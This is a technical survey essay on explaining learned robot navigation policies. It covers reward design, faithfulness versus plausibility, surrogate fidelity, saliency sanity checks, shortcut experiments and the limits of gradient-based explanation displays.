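# Explaining the decisions of learned robot policies: methods, faithfulness and limits

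## What a learned navigation policy is and what an explanation of it must answer

Explainable reinforcement learning is a field of AI research that tries to give people reasons for the behaviour of systems trained by reward. Mobile robots are one of its clearest cases. A small neural network can steer a wheeled robot through a furnished room without containing a map, a route or any readable rule. When the robot turns left in front of a chair, the network outputs only two numbers, a forward speed and a turning speed. Researchers have published more than two hundred papers on how to supply reasons for such behaviour, but they have not settled what counts as a reason or how to tell a true reason from one that only sounds right.

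### A robot with seventeen inputs

*Immersive Explainability* (de Heuvel, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated robot with a lidar, a scanner that measures distance with laser beams. The lidar sends out 360 rays in a horizontal circle, and software groups them into 15 sectors and keeps only the shortest distance in each. Two more numbers give the goal's distance and direction from the robot. These 17 numbers are the state, the information the robot acts on at a given moment. The action is the pair of speeds. The policy is the function that maps the state to an action, here a network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, which works out to about 46,000 adjustable weights.

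*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) distinguishes the full state of an environment from an observation, which contains only part of it. The 17 numbers are more precisely an observation, because they include no information about what is behind the chair or about motion. A person standing two metres away produces the same distances as a person walking towards the robot at that range, so the network issues the same command. Any explanation of this robot's command that cites the person's walking speed is therefore false, even if it sounds natural.

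### How reward shapes the network

Nobody writes instructions for turning or braking. The designers write a reward, a number that the simulator returns after every action. In the setup of de Heuvel and colleagues, reaching the goal earns 20 points, a collision costs 20 and running out of time costs 1. Much smaller penalties apply along the way: 0.001 for each step that passes, another 0.001 whenever an obstacle is closer than 0.4 m, and a tiny charge for jerky commands. Training looks for a policy with a high return, the sum of rewards from a moment on, in which later rewards count for less:

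G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a common choice, a goal 100 steps away is worth 20 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ now, or about 7.3 points, and a goal 200 steps away about 2.7. The time penalty removes at most 0.1 points per hundred steps, so at that setting nearly all the incentive to hurry comes from the discount. The penalty for closeness is also weak, since it takes 20,000 steps to add up to the penalty for one crash. This arithmetic partly explains the robot's behaviour by showing what training favoured, but it does not show what the trained network computes.

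A robot in the middle of a room does not yet know its return, so training relies on value functions, which estimate it. The state-value function V(s) is the return to expect from state s if the robot follows its policy. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the return to expect if it first takes action a and follows the policy afterwards. Q-learning, the textbook algorithm that Saulières uses as an example, starts with poor estimates and corrects them after each step:

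Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state the robot has arrived in, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. If the robot bumps into the chair, the estimate for the last command drops, and over many repetitions the drop spreads back to the commands that led there. A robot with continuous speeds has no finite list of actions to take a maximum over, so the usual remedy is to add a second network. One network, the critic, estimates Q. The other is the policy, and the algorithm adjusts its weights to raise the critic's estimate. After training, the robot needs only the policy.

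*Virtual-to-real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tai, Paolo and Liu, 2017) gave an early demonstration of a learned navigation policy on a real robot. The network received ten range readings from the front half-circle, the robot's previous velocity and the position of the target. Its reward was a bonus for arriving, a penalty for colliding, and otherwise an amount proportional to how much closer the robot had moved to the target since the last step. Training took 800,000 steps in simulation, almost 20 hours on one graphics card, and the network then drove a Turtlebot through an office without further adjustment. In narrow passages the robot did not always get through smoothly, and it sometimes rotated in a recovery manoeuvre that nobody had programmed, much like a programmed routine in conventional navigation software.

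### Five questions about one left turn

Suppose a chair stands 1.5 m in front of the robot, the goal is straight ahead beyond the chair, and the robot turns left. "Why did it do that?" can mean at least five different things.

An engineer who suspects that a sensor is dirty, or that the network ignores half of its scan, wants to know which inputs caused the turn. The answer is a weight for each of the 17 inputs at that moment.

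Someone else may want to know what would have changed the robot's decision, such as whether it would have passed the chair on the other side if the chair had been 30 cm further left. The effect on a single command is easy to find, since anyone with a copy of the network can change the distances in the scan and run the network again. Working out what the robot would have done over the following ten seconds is harder and requires a simulator, because each command changes the next scan.

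A person sharing the room is more likely to ask what the robot is trying to achieve. Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's division of "why" into "how come?" and "what for?". In their example, a user asks for a cold soft drink and the robot heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. "Your younger brother drank it this morning" answers "how come?". The answer to "what for?" is that the user will then have a cold drink when going out later. They argue that there is no such answer for a policy trained purely by reward, because all we can say is that the action should maximise cumulative reward. The same explanation would apply to a left turn or a right turn, so it doesn't tell the person in the room what the robot is trying to achieve.

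Whoever must approve the robot before it goes into service needs to know how it behaves in general. An explanation of one turn is not enough, and neither are explanations of fifty turns in the same corridor.

An explanation must also address why training produced this behaviour and not another, and examining the network alone may not answer that. Tai and colleagues trained the same kind of network with the same reward in two simulated rooms, one of which had obstacles closer around the starting point. The policy from the tighter room drove more smoothly and later completed the course in the office, while the policy from the more open room failed in preliminary real-world trials. A list of the inputs behind any single command would not reveal this difference in training. An engineer needs to know about it to decide what to retrain, and an investigator needs to know about it to determine whether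 a crash was bad luck or a defect in the training.

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to turn such needs into a technical standard, which the engineering association IEEE has since issued as IEEE 7001-2021. The draft grades transparency separately for users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. A robot reaches level 3 for its users if it has a "why did you just do that?" function, and level 4 if it can also respond to "what would you do if…?". For bystanders, the draft first says that the machine should identify itself as a machine, then that it should provide information about the data it records. Investigators need to trace the internal processes behind a malfunction, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, and the draft's levels for them specify increasingly detailed data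 logs. Level 2 is a time-stamped record of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs. Level 4 adds the reasons for the robot's high-level decisions.

For a neural policy, those two levels are very far apart. An investigator with the recorded inputs and a copy of the weights can rerun the network and reproduce the left turn. But the network doesn't compute a reason that a logger could store, so any reason in the log has to come from an explanation method and is subject to that method's errors.

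Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, showed 100 people short videos and written reports of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions from them. Only 9.8% were why-questions, and participants rated these second-lowest in importance among twelve categories. Questions about how the robot would handle possible trouble and how it makes sure it acts correctly made up 6.1% but were rated most important. Novices asked more about plain facts, such as what the robot had done, while people with more experience of robots asked more about difficult situations and how the robot made decisions.

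Research on explanation has concentrated on "why", which accounts for only a small share of these questions. However, the categories "how did you decide" (5.4%) and "how did you know" (6.4%) also ask for the grounds of an action, and together with the why-questions they make up about a fifth of the total. The participants were also watching clips of cooking and tidying on a screen, so their questions may differ from those of people in the path of a moving robot. Of the why-questions, 28% named an explicit alternative, such as asking why the robot packed an orange and not some other fruit. This finding carries over well to navigation, where "Why left?" usually means "Why left and not right?", and a list of important inputs does not by itself answer that question.

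### One decision or the whole policy, afterwards or by design

One of the two distinctions that organise most of the literature is between local and global explanations. A local explanation accounts for one action in one situation, such as a left turn at a chair. A global explanation describes the policy as a whole, for instance that the robot slows down whenever anything comes within a metre in front of it. Local explanations can each be right and still mislead a person who generalises from a few of them. A global explanation that fits in a paragraph has to leave out exceptions, and an accident may well be one of them.

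The other distinction is between post-hoc explanations and policies that people can read as they stand. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a finished policy, and it leaves the network as opaque as before. *WHY* (Korpan, Epstein and colleagues, 2017) describes a readable policy for robot navigation. The robot's controller, SemaFORR, uses small hand-written procedures called Advisors, each of which represents one consideration. Greedy favours getting close to the target, ElbowRoom favours distance from obstacles, and Explorer favours unfamiliar places. Fixed rules first require or veto certain moves. The Advisors then score every remaining move from 0 to 10, and the controller takes the move with the highest total.

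WHY turns the scores into a sentence. For each Advisor, it calculates how many standard deviations the chosen move's score lies above or below that Advisor's average. It drops every Advisor whose value is within 0.75 of zero and fits the rest into a template. It can also report the level of confidence in the choice and explain why the robot did not do something else. It can do all this because the reasons exist as separate quantities before the robot moves.

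Even so, the sentence can omit a reason that mattered. In the worked example that Korpan and colleagues give, four Advisors score four moves, and a long move forward wins by 22 points to 21. The resulting sentence mentions Greedy in favour and Explorer against, but leaves out ElbowRoom, without whose scores the two leading moves would tie at 12 points each. ElbowRoom gave the winning move a full 10, but it rated two other moves at 8 and 9, so its preference comes to only 0.71 standard deviations. A reader can spot the omission at once from the score table, which is the real advantage of the design. A network of 46,000 weights has no such table, so it is much harder to establish an explanation's faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects what produces the behaviour.

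The drawback of SemaFORR is that people had to devise and write every Advisor, work that learning by trial and error avoids. Reinforcement learning can also produce readable policies directly, as short rules or decision trees.

Saulières's survey covers papers up to 2024 and sorts them by what they try to explain: 176 address the policy as a whole, 90 a single action and 13 a sequence of actions. The survey notes that researchers have not agreed on a common classification, so another author would divide the work differently. The low count for sequences is still striking for navigation, because a detour around a table is a sequence. Someone who asks why the robot went the long way round is asking about the whole detour, not any one of the several hundred commands that made up the trip. Most methods that explain single actions by the importance of features produce heat maps over images, but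 a robot that senses 15 distances has no image. The evidence for the methods is also thin, because of the 238 papers that belong squarely to the field, 55 compared their explanations with those of another method and 55 tested them on people.

### From sensor readings to features

The network's own inputs are the obvious candidates for the terms of an explanation. A sector distance is interpretable in the minimal sense that a person can say what it measures, for example that the nearest thing between 24 and 48 degrees to the left is 1.5 m away, but it is a poor unit for explaining a left turn. One chair can cover two sectors, and it moves into others as the robot rotates, so the same reason appears under different sector numbers from one moment to the next. At 3 m a sector is about 1.3 m wide, and if a table leg and a wall both fall inside it, the network receives only the nearer distance.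 The reading also does not show whether the object is a wall or a person's shin. The two goal coordinates have none of these problems, because people would describe a destination by its distance and direction anyway.

Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, based on five applied projects, that a model is only as interpretable as its features. In one project, social workers used a risk score to screen reports of child abuse. The model was a linear regression, one of the most transparent kinds of model, with more than 400 features that people had chosen by hand and described in words. Most of the confusion still came from the features, such as one that read "role of child is sibling is FALSE".

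How abstract a feature should be depends on what the person will do with it. Instructors in online courses wanted broad concepts such as "participation", but security analysts found the raw network logs more useful than the features computed from them, because their next step was to look up particular internet domains. In surgeons' data, too, some aggregated features were harder to interpret than the original signals. For the robot, a technician looking for a faulty sensor needs the individual ray, while the person whose chair it was needs the word "chair".

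Zytek and colleagues therefore separate the features a model needs from the features its users need, and they ask for transformations that convert the first into the second. Their experience is with tabular data rather than sensors, but the same distinction applies to lidar. Tai and colleagues rescale every distance to a value between 0 and 1 before the network receives it. If 1 corresponds to the scanner's 10 m limit, an input of 0.15 has to be converted back to 1.5 m before a reader can interpret it. That conversion is exact, but matching distances to objects can introduce errors. De Heuvel and colleagues take this further step when they assign a lidar ray's score to whatever object the ray hits. Their network's input doesn't identify a chair, so "It slowed down because of the chair" is a claim about both the network and the software that matched distances to furniture. If the shortest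 ray in the sector actually came from a table leg beside the chair, the explanation is wrong even though the ray's score is right.

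## Faithful and plausible explanations, and how to test for faithfulness

A false explanation of why a robot turned can be as convincing as a true one. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness and plausibility separately because many papers had conflated them. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the way a model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. The paper is about language-processing software, but its definitions apply to any model. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations learns to produce convincing ones, but nothing in that training makes them accurate about the model they are supposed to explain.

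Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason, and assumes the prediction was based on that reason. A false reason that was unconvincing would at least make the judge hesitate.

### A robot that ignores obstacles

An invented robot whose policy can be written out in full shows the difference. The policy uses only the goal bearing, the angle between the robot's heading and the direction of the goal, and turns the robot toward the goal at half that angle per second. If the goal is 40 degrees to the right, the robot turns right at 20 degrees per second. Its scanner also measures distances to obstacles, but those readings don't affect the turn command.

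In training, the designers always placed the robot on a straight line between an obstacle and the goal, so the two were in opposite directions from it. When the goal was 40 degrees to the right, for example, the obstacle was 140 degrees to the left. The robot began every run by turning on the spot, and once it faced the goal, the obstacle was directly behind it.

In these runs, the robot turns in response to the goal's bearing. If the obstacle is removed, it still turns right at 20 degrees a second. If the goal is moved straight ahead, making its bearing zero, the robot stops turning, even with the obstacle still in place. The explanation "It turned away from the obstacle" is therefore false, although it fits every turn and would convince anyone who had watched the runs. Believing it could lead to a crash in an ordinary room, because with the goal 40 degrees to the right and a chair 30 degrees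 to the right, the robot turns towards the chair.

### What an explanation can be faithful to

"The goal bearing caused this turn" is a local explanation. "The robot always turns at half the goal bearing" is a global one, and a single counterexample refutes it. A third kind of explanation describes the internal computation, for example that one unit in the network represents the bearing and the output layer halves its value. The robot's commands alone cannot confirm this kind of explanation, because two networks with different weights can issue the same command for every possible input. Researchers who call an explanation faithful need to state whether they mean faithful to one action, to the whole policy or to the internal computation, because each requires different evidence.

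Jacovi and Goldberg found that a good part of the literature on faithfulness relies on an unstated assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. That assumption is wrong for claims about internal computation.

They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model, so the two will always differ on some input, and a determined critic will find it. They consider it unproductive to refute one method after another this way, as papers had been doing. They would prefer to measure how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. Suppose the invented robot's motors cannot turn it faster than 60 degrees a second. "It turns at half the goal bearing" is then exact for goals up to 120 degrees to either side and wrong for goals further behind, which make up a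 third of all directions. An engineer can use that explanation if its limit is stated, but stating a limit would not fix the explanation about the obstacle.

### Changing one thing at a time

Removing the obstacle and setting the bearing to zero are interventions. In an intervention, an experimenter changes one thing, holds the rest fixed and sees whether the behaviour changes. This gives the most direct evidence of what causes an action. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses interventions to define faithfulness for attributions, which assign each feature a number for its contribution to an output. An attribution is faithful, for a given model, set of interventions and tolerance, if its numbers predict the effects of those interventions to within the tolerance. For the invented robot's right turn, an attribution of 20 degrees a second to the goal bearing and zero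 to the obstacle predicts the effects of both interventions exactly.

The definition also requires that training has prepared the model for the altered inputs. The invented robot had never been in a room without an obstacle. It follows a fixed formula, so removing the obstacle causes no odd behaviour, but a real network might respond erratically to the unfamiliar scan, and an engineer could mistake that for evidence that the obstacle mattered. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) raises the same difficulty for data in general, because a removed feature has to be replaced with something, and the replacement may create artefacts or an input unlike anything in training. A lidar sector, for example, has to report some distance. Zero would mean an object touching the robot, and the scanner's maximum would mean open space. In a simulator, the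 engineer can avoid part of the problem by moving the object itself, so that all the distances change together as they would in a real room.

An intervention that changes nothing can also mislead. Suppose another robot brakes whenever it detects something within half a metre in either of two neighbouring sectors, and a wide box within that distance spans both. Blanking out either sector alone has no effect because the robot still detects the box in the other, even though the box is the reason it brakes.

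Two common scores for attributions give opposite results on this example. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes comprehensiveness as the drop in the model's output after removing the top-ranked features, and sufficiency as the drop after keeping only those features. An explanation that cites the left sector alone does perfectly on sufficiency, because that reading is enough to stop the robot, but scores zero on comprehensiveness, because removing the reading doesn't lower the output. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) considers both scores and a third, infidelity, which compares the attribution's numbers with the actual changes in output. The three scores can rank the same pair of explanations differently, so a claim that one method is more faithful than another is incomplete unless it specifies the test.

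### Agreement on every action

A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the policy, such as a short list of rules, and people read the surrogate in place of the network. The usual check is fidelity, the share of states in which the two choose the same action. *ReShap* (2026), which extracts readable policies for Atari games and a simulated lunar lander, uses this formula:

F = (1/|S|) Σ 1[π′(s) = π(s)]

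Here π is the original policy, π′ is the surrogate, and S is the set of states used to compare them. The bracket is 1 if the actions match and 0 otherwise. For a robot with continuous speeds, "match" has to mean "differ by less than some tolerance". S normally contains states that the policy visits, since those are the ones that matter in use.

One surrogate for the invented robot follows the rule "Turn until the obstacle is directly behind you, at half the remaining angle per second." With the obstacle 140 degrees to the left, the remaining angle is 40 degrees, so the surrogate turns right at 20 degrees a second, as the policy does. It matches the policy in every state of every training run, so its fidelity on those runs is 100%. Yet it uses only the obstacle's direction, which the policy ignores, and takes no account of the goal. If the obstacle were 30 degrees to the right, the surrogate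 would turn left at 75 degrees a second, while the policy would still turn right at 20.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, proved the general point with an equally small example in which two inputs always have the same value. The model outputs 1 when the second input is zero or more, and the surrogate outputs 1 when the first input is zero or more. The surrogate always agrees with the model on the data, but it uses the wrong feature. Real features rarely correlate perfectly, but the paper shows that a misleading surrogate with high fidelity still exists if a simple model can reconstruct the hidden feature from the others.

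Testing the surrogate on a larger and more varied set of states helps. If the designers place obstacles at random, the obstacle rule fails. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) contrasts agreement on a finite set of points with the stronger requirement that the surrogate give the same output as the policy for every input in the domain. A surrogate that met this requirement could not depend on the obstacle, because it would also have to match the policy when the obstacle stood somewhere else. It might still compute its answer differently from the policy. The requirement is also hard to check. For a robot with 17 inputs, testing every combination of only ten values per input would take 10¹⁷ tests. The survey connects this requirement with the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's warning that approximate surrogates add another layer of opacity and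 possible error.

Agreement on outputs has also proved a poor guide to agreement on causes in large models. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven language models on 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short texts. They deleted one sentence at a time from each prompt and recorded how far the model's preference for its answer shifted. For the typical pair of models, the squared correlation was 0.72 between answers (1 would be perfect agreement) but only 0.45 between the effects of the deletions. Part of that gap arises because two models can agree simply by both being right, and the gap narrows when the comparison holds the correct answer fixed.

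The study also found that attention patterns, which record how strongly a network weights each part of a text, were very similar across the models whose internals the researchers could inspect, with a typical squared correlation of 0.90. But these patterns were almost useless for predicting which deletions would matter.

A surrogate can have high fidelity and still miss what makes the model good at its task. In the regression experiments of *Faithful to What?* (2025), linear surrogates closely approximated a network's outputs but predicted the real quantity less accurately than the network did, and sometimes less accurately than a linear model fitted directly to the data. Similarly, if a surrogate for a navigation policy disagrees with the policy in only 2% of states, but those states are the narrow doorways, it misses the behavior an engineer most needs to understand.

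Fidelity is still worth measuring. A low score shows that the surrogate does not describe the policy. A high score justifies using the surrogate to predict the policy's commands under the test conditions, but it does not identify which features the policy used to choose those commands.

### Randomised networks and planted defects

An explanation that describes what a network has learned should change when the network loses that learning. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that matter to a classifier. They replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of one trained on the correct labels.

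Guided Backpropagation, a popular method at the time, failed the first test. Its maps barely changed even after the network had lost every learned weight, so they could not have shown what the network had learned. Plain gradients passed. With Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had lost their learned weights, although the signs of the scores no longer matched the original ones. A person comparing the two pictures could easily have concluded that the explanation had not changed. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures much like some saliency maps.

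Suppose software explains every turn the invented robot makes by pointing to the nearest obstacle. It would point to the same obstacle if the policy's weights were random, so it fails the test. It would pass if it also gave that obstacle an importance score equal to the turning speed, because the score would change whenever the weights did, but the explanation would still be wrong. Passing the test therefore shows only that an explanation depends on the network, which is not enough to make it faithful.

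Even a failed sanity check needs careful interpretation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images. Guided Backpropagation passed when the images were built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label.

None of this shows whether an explanation is correct, because nobody knows what the correct one would be. To get round this, researchers deliberately train a model to rely on something it shouldn't, then check whether the explanation method exposes it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) did this with two medical tasks and one dog-breed identification task. Attribution methods revealed visible shortcuts, such as a text tag in the picture, when the experimenters knew what to look for. When they didn't, none of the methods tested gave conclusive evidence that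 the model relied on the shortcut. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares explanations of models that have learned a shortcut with explanations of models that haven't, and concludes that some methods may help detect unknown shortcuts. However, someone auditing a single finished robot has no shortcut-free version of its model for comparison.

A planted defect is a reliable test of explanations only if the model uses it. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* separates the features that determine the right answer in the data from those that influence the model's output. In the invented robot's training runs, the obstacle's position perfectly predicted the correct turn, but the policy did not use it. Experimenters who assumed that the robot had learned this shortcut would have marked the true explanation wrong. They first need an intervention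 to confirm that the model uses the defect.

### Image classifiers with known shortcuts

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, combined several of these tests in one experiment. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained networks to name the garment. They also planted shortcuts in the training images: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background paired with a type of garment, or a tint over the whole picture. Each shortcut matched the correct answer in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. Accuracy fell when the shortcut no longer matched the garment, most sharply for the square and the tint, which confirmed that the networks were using it.

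The researchers then tried two main ways to train the habit away. One was to penalise the network during training when its saliency map put weight outside the garment, or to reward it when the map matched the garment's outline. The other was to add training images with everything but the garment blanked out.

They measured the results separately. Robustness was accuracy on images whose shortcut was random. Reliance was how well the network did with only the garment visible compared with only the shortcut visible. Plausibility was the share of the explanation's weight that fell on the garment, where a person would expect it. They used "fidelity" to mean an erasure score, not agreement with a surrogate. The score is high if the prediction collapses quickly when they erase the most important pixels first and holds up when they erase the least important first.

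Training on the explanations can make them look much better while hardly changing a network's behaviour. The share of weight on the garment rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy with random shortcuts rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on the garment-only images improved plausibility less, but it raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average and made the networks depend more on the garment.

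The erasure score followed neither pattern. In the 95% background condition, the smaller of the two networks became more robust and relied more on the garment after training with garment-only images, yet its erasure score fell for all six explanation methods. In the 95% square condition, combining all the training methods improved robustness, reliance on the garment and plausibility, but the erasure score fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the explanations had shifted towards the garment more than the network's behaviour had. The untreated network could score well because its explanations pointed at the coloured square, which it did use. A high erasure score means that the explanation matches what the network is sensitive to, whether or not that is good evidence.

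The pictures are synthetic, and the score depends on how the experimenter erases pixels, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to robots. The difference between the effects is harder to dismiss, because the researchers built the shortcuts and could check directly whether the networks relied on them.

### Why people's ratings do not measure faithfulness

When people rate an explanation, they measure its plausibility rather than its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that raters cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because if they already understood the model they would not need an explanation. They can only compare it with what they would expect. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), for example, reports both surrogate fidelity and how much 30 people with training in reinforcement learning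 trusted a surrogate decision tree for the game Ms. Pac-Man. The second measure describes the participants' reaction to the tree.

Lakkaraju and Bastani showed how misleading ratings can be. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, the two features that 47 law students had most firmly ruled out. They then showed 41 of the students either the model itself or one of three surrogates. Of those who saw the model, 9.1% would have trusted it enough to deploy it, compared with 88% of those who saw a surrogate that cited previous jail terms and missed court dates instead of race and gender. That surrogate agreed with the model in 98.2% of cases. The researchers had told everyone beforehand that the explanations showed only correlations. The difference is large, though only around ten people saw each version.

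A prediction test is stricter than a rating. People see an input and an explanation, and have to predict what the model will do. This test would not reveal the flaw in the invented robot's explanation either if the questions came from its training runs, because anyone who believed that the robot turned away from obstacles would predict the direction of every turn correctly.

Even a true explanation can leave people with a false belief. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, examined text classifiers in which one part selects words from a text and a second part classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the second part provably receives nothing else. Readers naturally assume that the decision came from what the words mean, but the first part may in effect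 have already made the decision and encoded it in its choice of words. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network on only the positions of the selected words. On a news task with four categories, its accuracy was between 35% and 42%, compared with 25% for guessing. This doesn't prove that the classifiers used such a code, but it shows that the selected positions carried information about the category that they could have used.

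Jacovi and Goldberg's diagnosis draws on research into how people explain each other's behaviour. People look for a chain of causes and also read an intention into it. A faithful explanation gets the causes right. They call the explanation aligned if the model also behaves consistently with the intention people will read into it. "It turned right because the goal was 40 degrees to the right" is true of the invented robot. But most listeners would take it to mean that the robot is trying to reach the goal, and would expect it to go round a chair on the way. The explanation will mislead them unless it adds that the robot does not respond to obstacles.

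### The case for usefulness

Researchers who study how people work with computers usually take the user's performance as the final measure of an explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats usefulness to the user as a third quality alongside faithfulness and plausibility. By this measure, even a perfectly accurate account of a robot policy's 46,000 weights would be useless to a person in the robot's path. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, argue that the right balance between faithfulness and plausibility depends on the application, and that a doctor who relies on an unfaithful explanation may harm a patient.

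Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights words in a text to explain its decisions. It highlights random meaningful words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking explanations more and make better decisions, although every explanation is false. The highlights help because they contain a hidden signal of whether the output is correct. If users need that signal, a confidence indicator would provide it without giving false reasons.

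This reply doesn't show that faithfulness always matters more. Someone who only has to decide whether to step aside may be well served by a light showing which way the robot is about to turn. A false explanation becomes a problem when people rely on the reason it gives. An engineer who believes that the invented robot avoids obstacles will not retrain it with obstacles in new places, and a certifier who believes the same may approve it for a furnished room. User tests might not have warned either of them, because the false explanation was useful every time in the training rooms.

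## A lidar robot whose gradients are projected onto objects

De Heuvel and colleagues built a virtual room where a visitor in a headset watches the robot with 17 inputs drive towards its goal. White outlines appear around the objects it passes, and the thicker the outline, the more that object influences the robot's decision at that moment. The visitor can read the display without knowing about neural networks or lidar sectors, but its accuracy depends on the calculation behind the outlines.

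### From a slope to an outline

De Heuvel and colleagues trained the policy with TD3 (Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient) for 500,000 steps in rooms with random obstacle and goal positions. TD3 trains two critics alongside the policy and uses the lower of their value estimates, because a single critic tends to overestimate the value of actions. The trained policy is deterministic, so the same 15 distances and two goal coordinates always produce the same forward and turning speeds.

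The explanation starts from the gradient, a list of slopes that give the change in an output for a small change in each input. Suppose the reading straight ahead shrinks from 1.50 m to 1.45 m and the forward speed drops from 0.30 to 0.29 metres per second. The slope for that reading is 0.01 divided by 0.05, or 0.2. For forward speed v and the lidar distances d₁ to d₁₅, the slopes are

gᵢ = ∂v/∂dᵢ

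A positive slope means that the robot would go faster if there were more open space in that direction, and a negative slope means that it would go faster if an obstacle were nearer. Most slopes in the study's scenes were positive or close to zero, as expected of a robot that slows down near furniture. De Heuvel and colleagues chose this method, called Vanilla Gradient, for its simplicity, since some alternatives need settings that can change the result considerably.

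The software then drops the signs and stretches the 15 values so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1:

gᵢ* = (|gᵢ| − min|g|) / (max|g| − min|g|)

Finally, it traces the lidar rays to the objects they hit. Each object receives the highest score among its rays, and the width of its outline is proportional to that score.

### What the outline leaves out

Each gradient is computed for a single output of the policy. De Heuvel and colleagues used only the forward speed because they considered its interaction with the turning speed too complex to communicate in this display. The display therefore doesn't explain why the robot turns left. If a chair makes the robot swerve without changing its forward speed, the display does not outline the chair for causing the swerve.

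The same group had already found a way to show how a robot steers in *EnQuery* (de Heuvel, Seiler and Bennewitz, 2024). They divided a scene into cells 25 cm wide, placed a similar lidar robot in each free cell, and let it turn on the spot until it settled in one direction. They then drew all the directions as a flow across the floor. The plot shows where the robot would head from anywhere in the room, provided nothing else moves, but it doesn't identify the inputs responsible.

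The goal is missing from the outlines too. A green circle marks it on the floor, but nothing shows its influence on the robot. De Heuvel and colleagues observed that the slopes for the goal coordinates were closer to zero than those for the lidar, and took this as a sign that the policy relies mainly on the lidar. That inference is shaky, because the robot began every scene facing its goal, and a robot like this plausibly drives fastest when the goal is straight ahead. Its speed would then be at a peak, where the slope for the goal's direction is zero, even if a goal behind the robot would bring it almost to a halt.

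Without the sign, a viewer cannot tell whether a highlighted object slowed the robot or sped it up. Most people will assume it slowed the robot, which is usually but not always right. Remman and Lekkas (2025), in *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR*, put a large cardboard box in front of a real TurtleBot3 with a learned policy, and the robot backed away to the left. They then searched by computer for extra obstacles that would make it drive forward. One solution was to add more obstacles in front. When they placed a smaller box slightly to the right of the large one, the robot did start forward. An unsigned display could have highlighted the smaller box, but viewers would probably have assumed that the box slowed the robot.

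Stretching the scores to fill the range from 0 to 1 makes different moments look alike. Slopes of 0.30, 0.06 and 0.02 become 1, 0.14 and 0. Slopes a hundred times smaller, from a moment when the robot barely responds to anything, give the same scores. The stretching also exaggerates small differences. Slopes of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28 become 1, 0.5 and 0, so an object that matters almost as much as the highest-scoring one loses its outline. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also takes absolute values of its saliency maps and normalises them.

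Taking the highest ray score for each object ranks a narrow object with one sensitive ray above a wide one with several moderately sensitive rays. If a box has one ray with a slope of 0.20 and a wall has five rays with slopes of 0.12 each, the box gets the thicker outline. But lengthening the box's single reading by 10 cm would raise the speed by about 0.02 metres per second, while lengthening all five of the wall's readings by 10 cm would raise it by about 0.06.

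### When an important input has no slope

A gradient can also miss an important input before any of this processing begins. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a network of one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) therefore outputs 1 − 1 = 0 at x = 0. Its output rises with x until both equal 1, then stays there, so at x = 2 the output is 1 and the slope is 0.

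For a robot, x could be the clear distance ahead in metres and f(x) its speed as a fraction of top speed. With 2 m of free floor, the robot drives at full speed, and another 10 cm would change nothing, so the slope of zero is correct. But the robot is driving at full speed because the floor ahead is free, and it would stop if the distance dropped to zero. *SmoothGrad* (2017) describes this as the difference between local sensitivity and global importance, and uses "saturate" for a function going flat.

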